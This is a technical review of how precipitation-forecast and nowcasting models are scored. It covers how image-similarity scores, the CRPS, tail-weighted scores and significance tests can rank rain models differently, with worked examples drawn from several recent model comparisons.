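| Shift | 3.73 | 0.832 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.776 | 0.678 |
| Rotation | 8.13 | 0.777 | 0.212 | 0.408 | 0.616 | 0.518 |
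| Brightening | 6.21 | 0.956 | 0.078 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 1.000 |
| Darkening | 4.26 | 0.946 | 0.061 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.078 |

The blurred map had the lowest squared error but the highest LPIPS, six times that of the darkened map. SSIM penalized blur less than its purpose suggests. The blurred map scored slightly higher on SSIM than the shifted one, and the two maps with altered intensity scored best.

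This matters for heavy rain because brightening altered only the strongest echoes. LPIPS still gave the brightened map a better score than a map that had the correct intensities but was shifted by four pixels. On a 1 km grid, that shift would be about 6 km, which could be acceptable for many warnings, while doubling the strongest echoes could trigger a false warning of extreme rain. Yan and colleagues also conclude that LPIPS penalises changes in intensity too little.

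The fractions skill score (FSS) was a perfect 1.000 for the brightened map, because the altered pixels were already above its threshold, and 0.078 for the darkened map, because many pixels fell below it. The result thus depended almost entirely on the threshold.

However, the test covered only one event, and the distortion strengths were arbitrary. A milder blur or a longer shift could have changed the order. A fairer test would use many events and adjust the distortions so that they all produced the same squared error.

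Brightening and darkening also altered different pixels, so they were not opposites. Darkening left the strongest echoes unchanged. Only the blur weakened them, and it also smoothed away detail, so the test can't show how the scores respond when a storm has the right shape but too weak a core. Because darkening did not change the strongest echoes, the darkened map's high CSI is weak evidence for Yan and colleagues' view that CSI usually favours forecasts that are too low.

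### Regional histogram divergence

Yan and colleagues designed their own score, regional histogram divergence (RHD), to tolerate small displacements without depending on a single threshold. It divides the map into patches and sorts the pixels of each patch into ten intensity bins, leaving out values close to zero. If O(b) is the share of observed pixels in bin b and F(b) the forecast share, the score for a patch is

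Σ O(b) ln[O(b)/F(b)],

summed over the bins. RHD is the average over all patches, and 0 is best. Moving rain around within a patch has no effect. Blurring raises the score, because it replaces a mixture of weak and strong echoes with intermediate ones.

In the distortion test, RHD was 0.57 for brightening, 0.58 for darkening, 0.61 for the shift, 1.11 for blur and 1.27 for rotation. It therefore penalised the two intensity changes almost equally and blur about twice as much. Rotation scored worst, although Yan and colleagues describe RHD as robust to spatial changes.

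RHD responds weakly to moderate errors in rare heavy rain. Suppose 90% of the wet pixels in an observed patch are light and 10% are heavy. A forecast with half as many heavy pixels has an RHD of only 0.02, and one with a tenth as many has 0.14. If the forecast has no heavy pixels, RHD is infinite unless F(b) is given a minimum value, and the score then depends on that minimum.

### SSIM and LPIPS in benchmark tables

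SSIM and LPIPS can rank the same models in nearly opposite orders. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NowcastDiT*, compared ten models on US radar data, forecasting 200 minutes ahead. Five were generative models, which can produce many different forecasts from the same radar history. The other five issue a single forecast. The table gives each score with its rank in brackets:

| Model | Type | CSI at 32 mm/h | LPIPS | SSIM |
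|---|---|---|---|---|
| NowcastDiT | Generative | 0.096 (1) | 0.183 (1) | 0.864 (8) |
| NowcastNet | Generative | 0.073 (2) | 0.201 (4) | 0.850 (10) |
| PreDiff | Generative | 0.070 (3) | 0.191 (2) | 0.863 (9) |
| DiT | Generative | 0.061 (4) | 0.195 (3) | 0.882 (6) |
| CasCast | Generative | 0.053 (5) | 0.205 (5) | 0.879 (7) |
| Earthformer | Single forecast | 0.030 (6) | 0.300 (7) | 0.899 (3) |
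| SimVP | Single forecast | 0.028 (7) | 0.299 (6) | 0.901 (1) |
| PhyDNet | Single forecast | 0.027 (8) | 0.301 (8) | 0.900 (2) |
| AlphaPre | Single forecast | 0.021 (9) | 0.301 (10) | 0.894 (5) |
| ConvLSTM | Single forecast | 0.017 (10) | 0.301 (9) | 0.898 (4) |

Every generative model scored better than every single-forecast model on LPIPS and heavy-rain CSI, but worse than all of them on SSIM. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.94 between LPIPS and heavy-rain CSI and −0.76 between SSIM and heavy-rain CSI. On SEVIR, the correlations are 0.83 and −0.55.

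A smooth forecast rarely reaches 32 mm/h, which lowers its CSI, and its blurred appearance raises its LPIPS. The agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't show that LPIPS measures skill for heavy rain. Among the five generative models on SEVIR, whose forecasts are all fairly sharp, the agreement largely disappears. DiffCast had the second-best CSI at the highest threshold but the worst LPIPS of the five, while PreDiff had the second-best LPIPS but the worst CSI.

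Xu and colleagues first trained NowcastDiT as an ordinary diffusion model, then trained it further to maximise a reward computed from CSI, SSIM and LPIPS. Its lead on CSI and LPIPS therefore partly reflects training on the metrics used to evaluate it. The comparison also omits the CRPS, which could have shown whether the extra training made the forecast probabilities worse.

In *RAINDIFF*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict on MeteoNet, a French radar dataset. Of six models, PhyDNet ranked second on SSIM but last on both LPIPS and average CSI. EarthFarseer, another single-forecast model, ranked first on CSI and last on SSIM. The paper's new model, RainDiff, ranked first on SSIM and LPIPS and second on CSI.

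LPIPS can also rank models differently from mean error. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of eight model versions on SEVIR, the diffusion model MCVD had the best LPIPS but the second-worst mean absolute error and average CSI. The three versions trained on squared error had the lowest mean errors, but they ranked fifth, sixth and eighth on LPIPS.

Image-similarity scores are not comparable between papers, even for the same model and dataset. PhyDNet's SSIM on SEVIR is 0.765 in *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers*, 0.725 in Xu and colleagues' table and 0.561 in Nguyen and colleagues'. The first paper used a shorter forecast period, but the other two predicted 20 maps from five earlier ones. Differences in resolution and data preparation can change the score by more than the gap between competing models.

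### CRPS and heavy-rain CSI

The CRPS can also favour a model that does poorly on heavy rain. Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer (2025), in *FlowCast*, compared three generative models and four single-forecast models on SEVIR and on ARSO, a Slovenian radar dataset. The highest threshold for ARSO was 39 dBZ, or roughly 10 mm/h:

| Model | CRPS, ARSO | CSI at 39 dBZ, ARSO | CRPS, SEVIR | CSI at top threshold, SEVIR |
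|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCast | 0.0209 (1) | 0.183 (1) | 0.0182 (1) | 0.202 (1) |
| PreDiff | 0.0211 (2) | 0.118 (6) | 0.0189 (2) | 0.128 (4) |
| CasCast | 0.0253 (3) | 0.142 (5) | 0.0201 (3) | 0.195 (2) |
| U-Net | 0.0264 (4) | 0.145 (3=) | 0.0273 (7) | 0.122 (5) |
| SimVP | 0.0267 (5) | 0.162 (2) | 0.0249 (4) | 0.137 (3) |
| Earthformer | 0.0270 (6) | 0.145 (3=) | 0.0252 (5) | 0.109 (6) |
| Earthfarseer | 0.0280 (7) | 0.104 (7) | 0.0256 (6) | 0.097 (7) |

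FlowCast came first in all four columns, so it led these models on both scores. PreDiff's rank depended on which score was used. On ARSO, its CRPS was within 1% of FlowCast's, but its CSI for heavy rain was 36% lower and below that of three of the single-forecast models.

PreDiff's low CSI may be partly due to the test method. Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer applied the threshold after averaging the eight members of each ensemble, and averaging flattens peaks. The published CSI and false-alarm figures imply that PreDiff's ensemble mean reached 39 dBZ only about a third as often as the observations did. Individual members may have reached it much more often.

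*Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* reports an even clearer reversal on SEVIR. Without guidance, its new model had the best CRPS and SSIM in a comparison with eight others, but the lowest CSI averaged over six thresholds. Starting generation from a noisy Earthformer forecast instead of pure noise improved the CSI by 15%, from 0.386 to 0.446, but worsened the CRPS by 15%, from 0.0190 to 0.0219. According to the paper, this start makes the ensemble members more alike, which helps their average when Earthformer has placed the rain correctly but leaves out other possibilities when it has not.

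Guidance also raised the new model's CSI to 0.428 but made its CRPS slightly worse. It increased forecast rainfall too, so the higher CSI may come simply from wetter forecasts, according to the paper. This matches the German experiment with wet-biased data, in which a larger guidance scale raised CSI even when the model greatly over-predicted heavy rain.

On 177 SEVIR events labelled as floods, the new model's CRPS was 43% lower (better) than CasCast's, but its Heidke skill score was 9% lower (worse). The two scores can therefore rank models differently in dangerous weather. Some of the 177 events came from the training data, so the figures don't measure how well either model would perform on new floods.

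### How these papers compute the CRPS

The CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error, so a column headed "CRPS" can mix single forecasts with ensembles. The score rewards ensembles for expressing uncertainty, which a single forecast can't do. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who reports only the correct mean has an expected CRPS of 0.80σ. Reporting the whole distribution lowers it by 29%, to 0.56σ.

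FlowCast's CRPS on SEVIR was 27% lower than that of SimVP, the best single-forecast model. Expressing uncertainty could therefore explain most of the gap, even if FlowCast predicted where rain would fall no better than SimVP did. But rain isn't normally distributed, so the benefit of expressing uncertainty can be smaller. In the flood town, reporting the true distribution instead of 5 mm every day lowers the score only from 10 to 9 mm. The comparison would be fairer if SimVP's forecasts were first converted to distributions, for example with EasyUQ, the correction for single forecasts described earlier.

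Some papers also simplify the ensemble. Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer describe fitting a normal distribution, or Gaussian, to the members at each pixel. With mean μ, standard deviation σ, observation x and z = (x − μ)/σ, the score is

CRPS = σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π},

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ its density. This formula uses only the mean and spread of the members, so it has the same blind spot as the spread-skill ratio.

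Ensemble B in the flood town has the true distribution, with a mean of 15 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm. A normal curve fitted to it gives a 31% chance of negative rain and only a 0.2% chance of more than 100 mm, when the true chance is 10%. The fit raises B's average score from 9 mm to 14.8 mm. An ensemble with every member at 5 mm has no spread, so it still scores 10 mm and now beats B, even though it gives no chance of a flood. The Gaussian-fitted CRPS is therefore not a proper score for raw ensembles of rain.

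The distortion may be smaller in FlowCast's tests because they use radar scales that are less skewed than rainfall in millimetres, but the data still contain many zeros. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* instead gives the formula based on distances between ensemble members, which keeps the members' full distribution.

Small ensembles also inflate the CRPS if it is computed without the fair correction. Random sampling alone raises the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast by 10% with ten members, as in the rectified-flow paper, and by 25% with four, as in *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a six-hour radar model from Microsoft. Comparisons within each paper are fairer if every ensemble has the same size, but four members still can't express probabilities between 0% and 25%, including the small risks that matter most for extreme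 rain.

The unit of measurement matters too. SEVIR records vertically integrated liquid, the amount of liquid water in the column of air above each point, and stores it as pixel values from 0 to 255. Above a pixel value of 18, the amount in kg/m² is

exp[(pixel − 83.9)/38.9].

Both *FlowCast* and the rectified-flow paper report the CRPS on this compressed scale. The six usual SEVIR thresholds correspond to about 0.15, 0.8, 3.5, 7, 12 and 32 kg/m². The range from 12 to 32 kg/m² covers 38 pixel values, about as many as the range from 1 to 2.7 kg/m².

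The slope of this scale, 38.9 divided by the precipitation amount, acts as the weight in a threshold-weighted CRPS. A threshold at 32 kg/m² therefore gets 1/32 of the weight of one at 1 kg/m², which further reduces the already small contribution of heavy rain.

PySTEPS forecasts rain by extrapolating the movement of existing radar echoes and adding random variation. Wang and colleagues found that it had a better CRPS than the generative model NowcastNet in all three test regions (the United States, Europe and China), even though the test sets deliberately favoured strong rain. They explain that the CRPS weights every location equally, so conservative forecasts can remain competitive even after losing their skill at high thresholds.

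### The case for realistic maps

Forecasters look at the pattern of rain on a radar map as well as the amount at each pixel. Yan and colleagues, two of whom were at the Hong Kong Observatory, argue that sharp maps help forecasters understand how a severe rainstorm will develop and diagnose rapid changes in the weather. Scores computed separately at each pixel can miss the difference between a continuous line of storms and scattered showers, which can require different warnings.

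Image scores can also detect over-forecasting that raises CSI. On radar data from Hong Kong, Yan and colleagues trained ConvLSTM once with ordinary squared error and once with extra weight on heavy rain. The weighting raised the average CSI from 0.277 to 0.348, but LPIPS worsened from 0.306 to 0.380 and SSIM from 0.666 to 0.554. The weighted model severely over-predicted rain. Mean absolute error rose by 48%, which showed the problem just as clearly, so image scores were not essential in this case.

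The case for realistic maps is stronger than the case for using LPIPS to measure realism. Its weights come from people's judgements of ordinary images, and meteorologists may notice different errors in a radar map. A map can also look realistic but show the storm over the wrong town.

### Power spectra as a check on sharpness

A power spectrum measures sharpness without a neural network trained on photographs. It splits a map into waves of different lengths and records the squared amplitude (power) at each wavelength, averaged over all directions. A forecast with much less power than the observations at short wavelengths is too smooth at those scales.

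Wang and colleagues applied this check to forecasts two, four and six hours ahead. SimVPv2, a single-forecast network, progressively lost power at medium and short wavelengths, while MW-Nowcast's spectrum stayed close to the observed one throughout. Unlike LPIPS, the spectrum shows which sizes of feature are missing and whether the forecast has too little or too much variation. It also depends strongly on intensity, since halving every rain rate on a map reduces the power at every wavelength to a quarter.

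But the spectrum leaves out the phase of the waves, which determines where the rain is. Shifting the whole pattern, with rain that leaves one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, doesn't change the spectrum. Random speckle can also replace missing power at short wavelengths without adding any realistic storms. When Yan and colleagues trained a network to match only the amplitudes of the waves in the moving-digit videos, it produced meaningless images with an FSS of 0.002.

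A forecast can therefore have a good spectrum but no skill for extreme rain. In Wang and colleagues' US test, PySTEPS and MW-Nowcast matched the observed spectrum about equally well at a lead time of six hours. But the CSI for PySTEPS at 64 mm/h, which allowed for small displacements, had fallen close to zero by about three hours.

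## How rankings of rain models change with the score

A score's weaknesses matter in practice only if they change which model a weather service would choose. Researchers can check this by scoring the same past forecasts in several ways. In several recent comparisons, the model that was better on average was not better for heavy rain.

### GraphCast and HRRR at US rain gauges

Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with HRRR (High-Resolution Rapid Refresh), a physics-based US model. HRRR's grid cells are 3 km across, and GraphCast's are about 25 km. The comparison used 973 forecasts, one a day from January 2022 to August 2024, and started in 2022 because GraphCast's developers had trained it on data through 2021. Loveday and Hertneky scored six-hour rain totals up to 48 hours ahead against gauges at automated US weather stations, giving less weight to stations in dense clusters.

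The simplest comparison uses only the forecast for the grid cell at the gauge. Loveday and Hertneky also used pseudo-ensembles, which treat each grid cell in a rectangle around the gauge as an equally likely member. For example, if 63 of the 567 cells in a rectangle have more than 50 mm, the forecast chance of more than 50 mm at the gauge is 11%.

A fair comparison needs rectangles of similar size. One GraphCast cell covers about the same area as 7 by 9 HRRR cells, and a block of 3 by 3 GraphCast cells about the same as 21 by 27 HRRR cells. Besides the CRPS, they computed the twCRPS above the local 99th and 99.9th percentiles:

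| Area around the gauge | CRPS | twCRPS, 99th percentile | twCRPS, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell from each model | HRRR better for 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times | HRRR never significantly better |
| About 21 by 27 km | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only | HRRR never significantly better |
| About 63 by 81 km | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only | HRRR significantly better at six hours only |

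A fixed threshold of 50 mm gave results similar to those for the 99.9th percentile. HRRR starts from radar data, which may explain its advantage for heavy rain in the first hours, but Loveday and Hertneky did not test this.

The comparison over the smaller area is uneven because it sets 63 HRRR values against one GraphCast value, which can't represent uncertainty. It is more even over the larger area, although GraphCast's nine values still allow only coarse probabilities.

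### How a model that rarely forecasts heavy rain can win the tail score

GraphCast won the point-to-point tail score even though it forecast heavy rain far too rarely. HRRR's rain amounts closely matched the distribution of the gauge readings, while GraphCast's heavy amounts were much too low. Grid size explains only part of that shortfall. Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR over 63 cells to match the area of one GraphCast cell, and this reduced HRRR's heavy amounts by much less than GraphCast's shortfall.

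The double penalty explains the result. For a single forecast value x, an observation y and a threshold t, the twCRPS is

|max(x, t) − max(y, t)|.

Suppose the threshold is 20 mm, and 60 mm falls at one gauge while another gauge 10 km away stays dry. HRRR forecasts a 60 mm storm but places it over the dry gauge, and the storm covers nine of the 63 HRRR cells around each gauge. GraphCast forecasts 15 mm at both gauges.

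| Forecast | twCRPS at the wet gauge | twCRPS at the dry gauge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRRR, one cell | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| GraphCast, one cell | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| HRRR, 63 cells | 29.4 | 0.8 | 30.2 |

GraphCast gives no warning of heavy rain but scores better than the single-cell HRRR forecast, which is penalised for both a miss and a false alarm. When neighbouring cells are included, HRRR gives both gauges a one-in-seven chance of 60 mm and has the best total score.

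More generally, a single-value forecast has the best expected twCRPS when it equals the median of max(Y, t), where Y is the uncertain rain amount and t is the threshold. Forecasting an amount above the threshold therefore improves the expected score only if rain above the threshold is more likely than not. Extreme rain is rarely that likely a day or two ahead, so the point-to-point test favours a model that stays below the threshold.

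The same limit appears in the Brier score at each threshold. For single-valued forecasts, the Brier score is the share of cases that are misses or false alarms. If a model forecasts an event as often as it happens, misses and false alarms are equally common and the score is 2p(1 − H), where p is the event's frequency and H is the hit rate. A model that never forecasts the event scores p, so the first model scores better only if it detects more than half of the events.

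Loveday and Hertneky's Brier curves fit this explanation. In the six-hour forecasts, HRRR had the lower score at thresholds below about 5 mm for every neighbourhood. In the 30-hour forecasts, it did so only for some. Where the two models' curves crossed, they usually crossed at a higher threshold when the HRRR neighbourhood was larger. The six-hour and 30-hour forecasts cover the same hours of the day, so the daily cycle of storms can't explain the change between them.

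### Correcting the forecasts before scoring them

A forecaster who knows that GraphCast is too dry can allow for it. Loveday and Hertneky therefore also computed potential scores, which rate forecasts after a statistical correction. They replaced the forecast value at each position in the neighbourhood with the median gauge reading that went with such values, and required that a higher forecast never lead to a lower corrected amount. They used this method instead of EasyUQ.

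HRRR had a better potential CRPS than GraphCast over the smaller area at all lead times. Over the larger area, HRRR was better at short lead times, but the two models' scores then converged. On the potential twCRPS, HRRR was better six hours ahead over both areas. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly better over the larger area, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Using medians probably makes this a weak test for extremes. A corrected value can exceed the local 99th percentile only if rain that heavy followed such forecasts at least about half the time. At longer lead times, the correction would therefore move nearly all of both models' values below this threshold, and their tail scores would converge even if one model were more informative. A correction that produced full distributions would preserve smaller probabilities, such as a 20% chance of heavy rain.

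Two other regional comparisons found no clear advantage for machine learning in heavy rain. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) compared a machine-learning ensemble with MEPS, the physics-based ensemble for the Nordic region, and found similar Brier skill for rain across thresholds. Slides published by ECMWF describe a machine-learning version of West-WRF, a weather model for the western United States. In tests on the winters of 2020 to 2023, the physics-based version forecast heavy precipitation better.

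### Checking whether a difference is due to chance

Two models almost never have exactly the same average score, so a ranking needs a test against chance. The Diebold–Mariano test uses the difference between the two models' scores on the same occasion. This pairing removes much of the variation caused by the weather itself, because a stormy day tends to raise both scores. If d̄ is the mean of n daily differences, the test statistic is

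DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. For large samples, a statistic beyond about ±2.58 means the 99% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

The covariances matter because a weather pattern that suits one model can last for several days. Suppose the correlation between daily differences is 0.3 for days one apart and is multiplied by 0.3 for each further day. V is then 1.86 times γ₀, and 973 days give only as much information as 524 independent ones. Loveday and Hertneky used a version of the Hering and Genton test, which fits a smoothly decaying curve to the covariances. Adding up the raw estimates instead can give a negative estimate of the variance, which can't be correct.

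Neighbouring gauges are an even larger problem, because one misplaced storm affects many of them. If the average correlation between 800 gauges is only 0.02, their mean is no more precise than the mean of 47 independent gauges. Loveday and Hertneky dealt with this by averaging over all the gauges first, leaving a single difference for each forecast and lead time.

The block bootstrap is another way to allow for correlation. The evaluator divides the record into blocks of, for example, ten consecutive days and draws blocks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original. Each block includes both models' scores at every gauge. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 99% of the average score differences between the models forms a 99% confidence interval. The blocks must be longer than the weather patterns that link one day to the next, but short enough to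 leave many blocks to draw from.

Neither method can make up for a lack of extreme events. If one model beats another in a single storm and they tie otherwise, more than a third of the bootstrap samples would show no advantage, because each sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out the block that contains the storm. The advantage would have to come from at least six separate blocks for the 99% interval to exclude zero. The Diebold–Mariano test is also less reliable in such cases because it assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed.

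In Loveday and Hertneky's archive, each gauge has at most 973 six-hour totals at each lead time. If the thresholds are accurate, about ten of those totals exceed the 99th percentile and about one exceeds the 99.9th. Pooling the gauges gives many more cases, but there are far fewer independent storms than cases.

HRRR's only significant win at the 99.9th percentile was one of 24 comparisons (three pairings at eight lead times). If the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one 99% interval excluding zero would be about 21%. The win is still credible because HRRR also did better at short lead times above the 99th percentile.

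The same shortage of cases affects calibration checks. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) tested statistical corrections for ensemble rain forecasts. The forecasts very rarely gave a high probability of heavy rain, so chance strongly affected how often heavy rain followed such a forecast.

### Four global ensembles compared on satellite rain

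*Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) introduces Laxmi, a model with the same design as AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, but trained on rain from the satellite product IMERG instead of ERA5. The paper compares Laxmi with AIFS-CRPS and with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 94 starting times between February and December 2024. Each ensemble had 50 members, and IMERG served as the truth between 60°S and 60°N.

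They reported how far Laxmi led each of the other two ensembles one day ahead. The first three rows of the table use those figures to express every score relative to Laxmi's, which is set to 100:

| Score for daily rain | Laxmi | AIFS-CRPS | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-mean RMSE (lower is better) | 100 | 109.5 | 109.8 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 100 | 123.9 | 125.2 |
| Brier skill, 95th percentile (higher is better) | 100 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
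| Spread-skill ratio (1 is ideal) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Laxmi came first on all four measures, and its lead over both models lasted for the full 15 days. Second place depended on the measure: AIFS-CRPS was very slightly ahead of IFS on RMSE and CRPS, while IFS was slightly ahead on Brier skill and clearly ahead on spread. Except for spread, the differences between these two models are under 2% and may be due to chance.

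Schmitt and colleagues also plotted Brier skill at the 90th and 99th percentiles but gave numbers only for the 95th. Daily rain exceeds its local 95th percentile on about 18 days a year, so the table provides little information about rain that causes floods.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's average score, but an interval for the paired difference between two models is more useful for ranking them. If two models' scores vary equally from one forecast start to the next and have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is less than a third of what it would be if the scores were independent. Two models can therefore differ significantly even when their individual intervals overlap.

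The fourth model, NeuralGCM, combines a physics-based core with neural networks. Its version for rain was also trained on IMERG, but its grid cells are 2.8° wide, or about 300 km. Schmitt and colleagues therefore averaged Laxmi's forecasts to the same coarse grid before comparing the two models. Laxmi was better on RMSE, CRPS and Brier skill, by more than 10% according to the paper, and the models had similar spread-skill ratios. A day's rain averaged over an area 300 km wide has few of the local peaks that cause flash floods, so this comparison can't show which model forecasts those peaks better.

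Lang and colleagues, who developed AIFS-CRPS, checked its rain forecasts against surface observations. It was more skilful than the IFS ensemble for about the first eight days but less skilful towards the end of the forecast, which they suggest was likely due to its smaller spread.

### Reading Laxmi's lead for heavy rain

Laxmi's CRPS was 19% lower than that of AIFS-CRPS, and its Brier skill at the 95th percentile was 57% higher. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that its lead widens for heavy rain, but the two percentages measure different things. The Brier skill score is

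BSS = 1 − BS/BS₀,

where BS is the model's Brier score and BS₀ that of a forecast based on past observations for the same time of year. If AIFS-CRPS had a skill of 0.2, an increase of 57% would raise it to 0.31. The Brier score itself would fall only from 0.80 to 0.69 of BS₀, or by 14%. The Brier score would improve by more than the CRPS only if AIFS-CRPS had a skill above about 0.25.

Stronger evidence comes from how often each model forecast heavy rain. Over all lead times, Laxmi forecast more than 50 mm in a day 68% as often as IMERG recorded it, compared with about 30% for both AIFS-CRPS and IFS. Above 100 mm, the figures were 38% for Laxmi and 17% for IFS. Above 300 mm, however, Laxmi forecast no events, while IFS forecast about a tenth of the observed number. Schmitt and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of events the models "captured", but the percentages only compare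 frequencies and don't show whether the models forecast the rain in the right place on the right day.

A smaller test did check the location. It covered ten tropical systems that made landfall in India between March 2024 and September 2025, with forecasts started at least 72 hours before landfall. For each storm, Schmitt and colleagues recorded which ensemble had the best Brier score for the total rain over four days:

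| Threshold | Laxmi best | AIFS-CRPS best | IFS best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 mm combined (20 comparisons) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 150 mm | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 250 mm | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the three models were equally good, Laxmi would win at least seven of ten storms only about 2% of the time. At 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS tie with five wins each, which is weak support for Schmitt and colleagues' conclusion that IFS remains "essential" for the heaviest rain. Laxmi had the lowest average Brier score at every threshold, so it ranks first even at 250 mm when scores are averaged instead of wins counted.

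The choice of storms also limits the test. All ten reached India, so the test leaves out storms that a model wrongly predicted would reach India.

### Average gains that do not last for heavy rain

A model can have skill for ordinary rain at much longer lead times than for heavy rain. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) tested NeuralGCM forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. On the 2.8° grid, NeuralGCM beat the ECMWF ensemble for all 15 days on both the CRPS and the 95th-percentile Brier score.

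They also compared NeuralGCM with climatology, an ensemble of past observations from the same time of year. NeuralGCM had a better CRPS and RMSE for all 15 days, but its Brier score at the 95th percentile was worse after day seven. Past observations therefore gave better probabilities of heavy rain in the second week. Climatology is calibrated by construction, apart from sampling error and changes in climate, so once little predictable information is left, even a small error in a model's probabilities can make its score worse than climatology's.

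*CSU-PCAST* reports a similar pattern. The study trained its model's rain forecasts on IMERG and compared the model with GEFS, the US global ensemble, in January and July 2023, using 30 members for each. The new model had the better CRPS throughout the 15-day forecast, and the better Brier score at thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 5 mm in six hours. At 10 and 20 mm, its Brier score was better until about days eight to ten, after which GEFS was slightly better.

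However, the new model was still ahead on CSI at 10 and 20 mm in the second week. The two scores can rank models differently because CSI doesn't measure the quality of the forecast probabilities.

The study also tested further training on forecasts from the US global model, which supplied the rain model's starting conditions. CSI stayed about the same at thresholds from 0.1 to 5 mm but got worse at 10 and 20 mm, so a developer who checked only light rain would have missed the decline.

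*CSU-PCAST* gives no confidence intervals, and its tests cover only two months. A new forecast started every six hours, so the 124 forecasts in each month share most of their weather. The researchers interpolated the GEFS forecasts from a coarser grid to 0.25°. Interpolation tends to smooth peaks, which may have put GEFS at a disadvantage for heavy rain.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* tested the calibration of GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, a version of AIFS-CRPS, by measuring how often the observed rainfall in 2022 to 2024 was within each ensemble's 90% forecast interval. This happened less often when the observed rainfall exceeded its local 95th percentile than over all cases.

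Selecting cases by their outcome exaggerates the problem. The long-run distribution is calibrated, but its 90% interval ends at the 95th percentile, so the interval contains none of the selected amounts, which are all higher.

The study then widened or narrowed the intervals as new observations arrived, until they contained close to the intended share of all outcomes. This barely changed the CRPS, so two ensembles can have nearly the same CRPS even when only one has reliable forecast intervals.

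### Correcting rain forecasts in East Africa

Statistical correction can improve the average score while making the heaviest rain less realistic. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests cGAN, a neural network that meteorologists in the region use every day. It turns the 50-member IFS ensemble into 1,000 possible rain maps that resemble IMERG.

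The uncorrected IFS ensemble's average CRPS for daily rain was worse than climatology's after two to three days. With cGAN correction, it was better than climatology's for all seven days. But cGAN underestimated the frequency of rain above about 80 mm a day even more than the uncorrected ensemble did.

Cooper and colleagues then applied quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount of the same rank. This corrected the frequency of heavy rain but made the average CRPS worse. cGAN alone therefore ranks higher on the CRPS, while the version with quantile mapping ranks higher when the distributions of rain amounts are compared.

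This conflict can be avoided. Over many days, the pooled members of a perfectly calibrated ensemble have the same distribution as the observations. Quantile mapping forces forecasts to match the observed distribution without using any information about which days will be wet. If the network predicts 60 mm on the wrong day, the mapping may turn it into 90 mm and increase the error.

Cooper and colleagues did not compute a tail-weighted score. Their evidence about the heaviest rain comes from distributions that ignore dates, so it does not show whether cGAN gave worse warnings of individual events.

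They also corrected forecasts from IFS and from two machine-learning models, FuXi and GraphCast, with isotonic distributional regression, the method behind EasyUQ. After correction, all three had an average CRPS similar to cGAN's. Corrected GraphCast was slightly ahead over the whole region, mainly because it did well over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. cGAN was better in the populated areas of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda. The ranking therefore depended on whether the average weighted all areas equally or gave more weight to populated ones.

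Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second year instead of running a formal significance test. The first test year ran from June 2023 to June 2024 and the second from September 2024 to September 2025. The order of the models was largely the same in both years, but the differences over the Indian Ocean were not. Cooper and colleagues attribute part of the gap in the regional average to individual weather systems. Comparing two years can show that a result is unstable, but two years are too few to estimate how much a ranking varies from year to year.

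### How the choice of observations can move a ranking

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the observations. Suppose 50 mm of rain falls on a typical stormy day, but the satellite product records 60 mm. A model trained on the satellite data forecasts 58 mm, and another model forecasts 48 mm. Their errors are 2 and 12 mm against the satellite data, but 8 and 2 mm against the true amount. Scoring against the satellite data therefore ranks the worse model first, and adding more test days would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the ranking.

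Schmitt and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of rain across the islands around Indonesia was more than twice as high in IMERG as in ERA5. A model trained on ERA5 rain is therefore at a disadvantage when scored against IMERG, while Laxmi has an advantage.

Errors in the observations also distort the spread-skill ratio. Suppose a large ensemble has exactly the right spread, and the satellite's errors are independent of the forecast errors and just as large. The squared error then doubles, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.71. An ensemble trained on the same satellite product can learn to include the satellite's errors in its spread. Part of Laxmi's better ratio may therefore reflect uncertainty in IMERG rather than in the weather.

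In an appendix to *CSU-PCAST*, the model's ranking against GEFS changed with the rain dataset. When the researchers trained the model on IMERG and tested it against IMERG, it was better than GEFS on most measures. When they used ERA5 for both, it was marginally worse on every measure for January 2023. The training and test data changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The ERA5-trained model was slightly ahead of GEFS again when its forecasts started from ERA5 instead of the US weather service's analysis.

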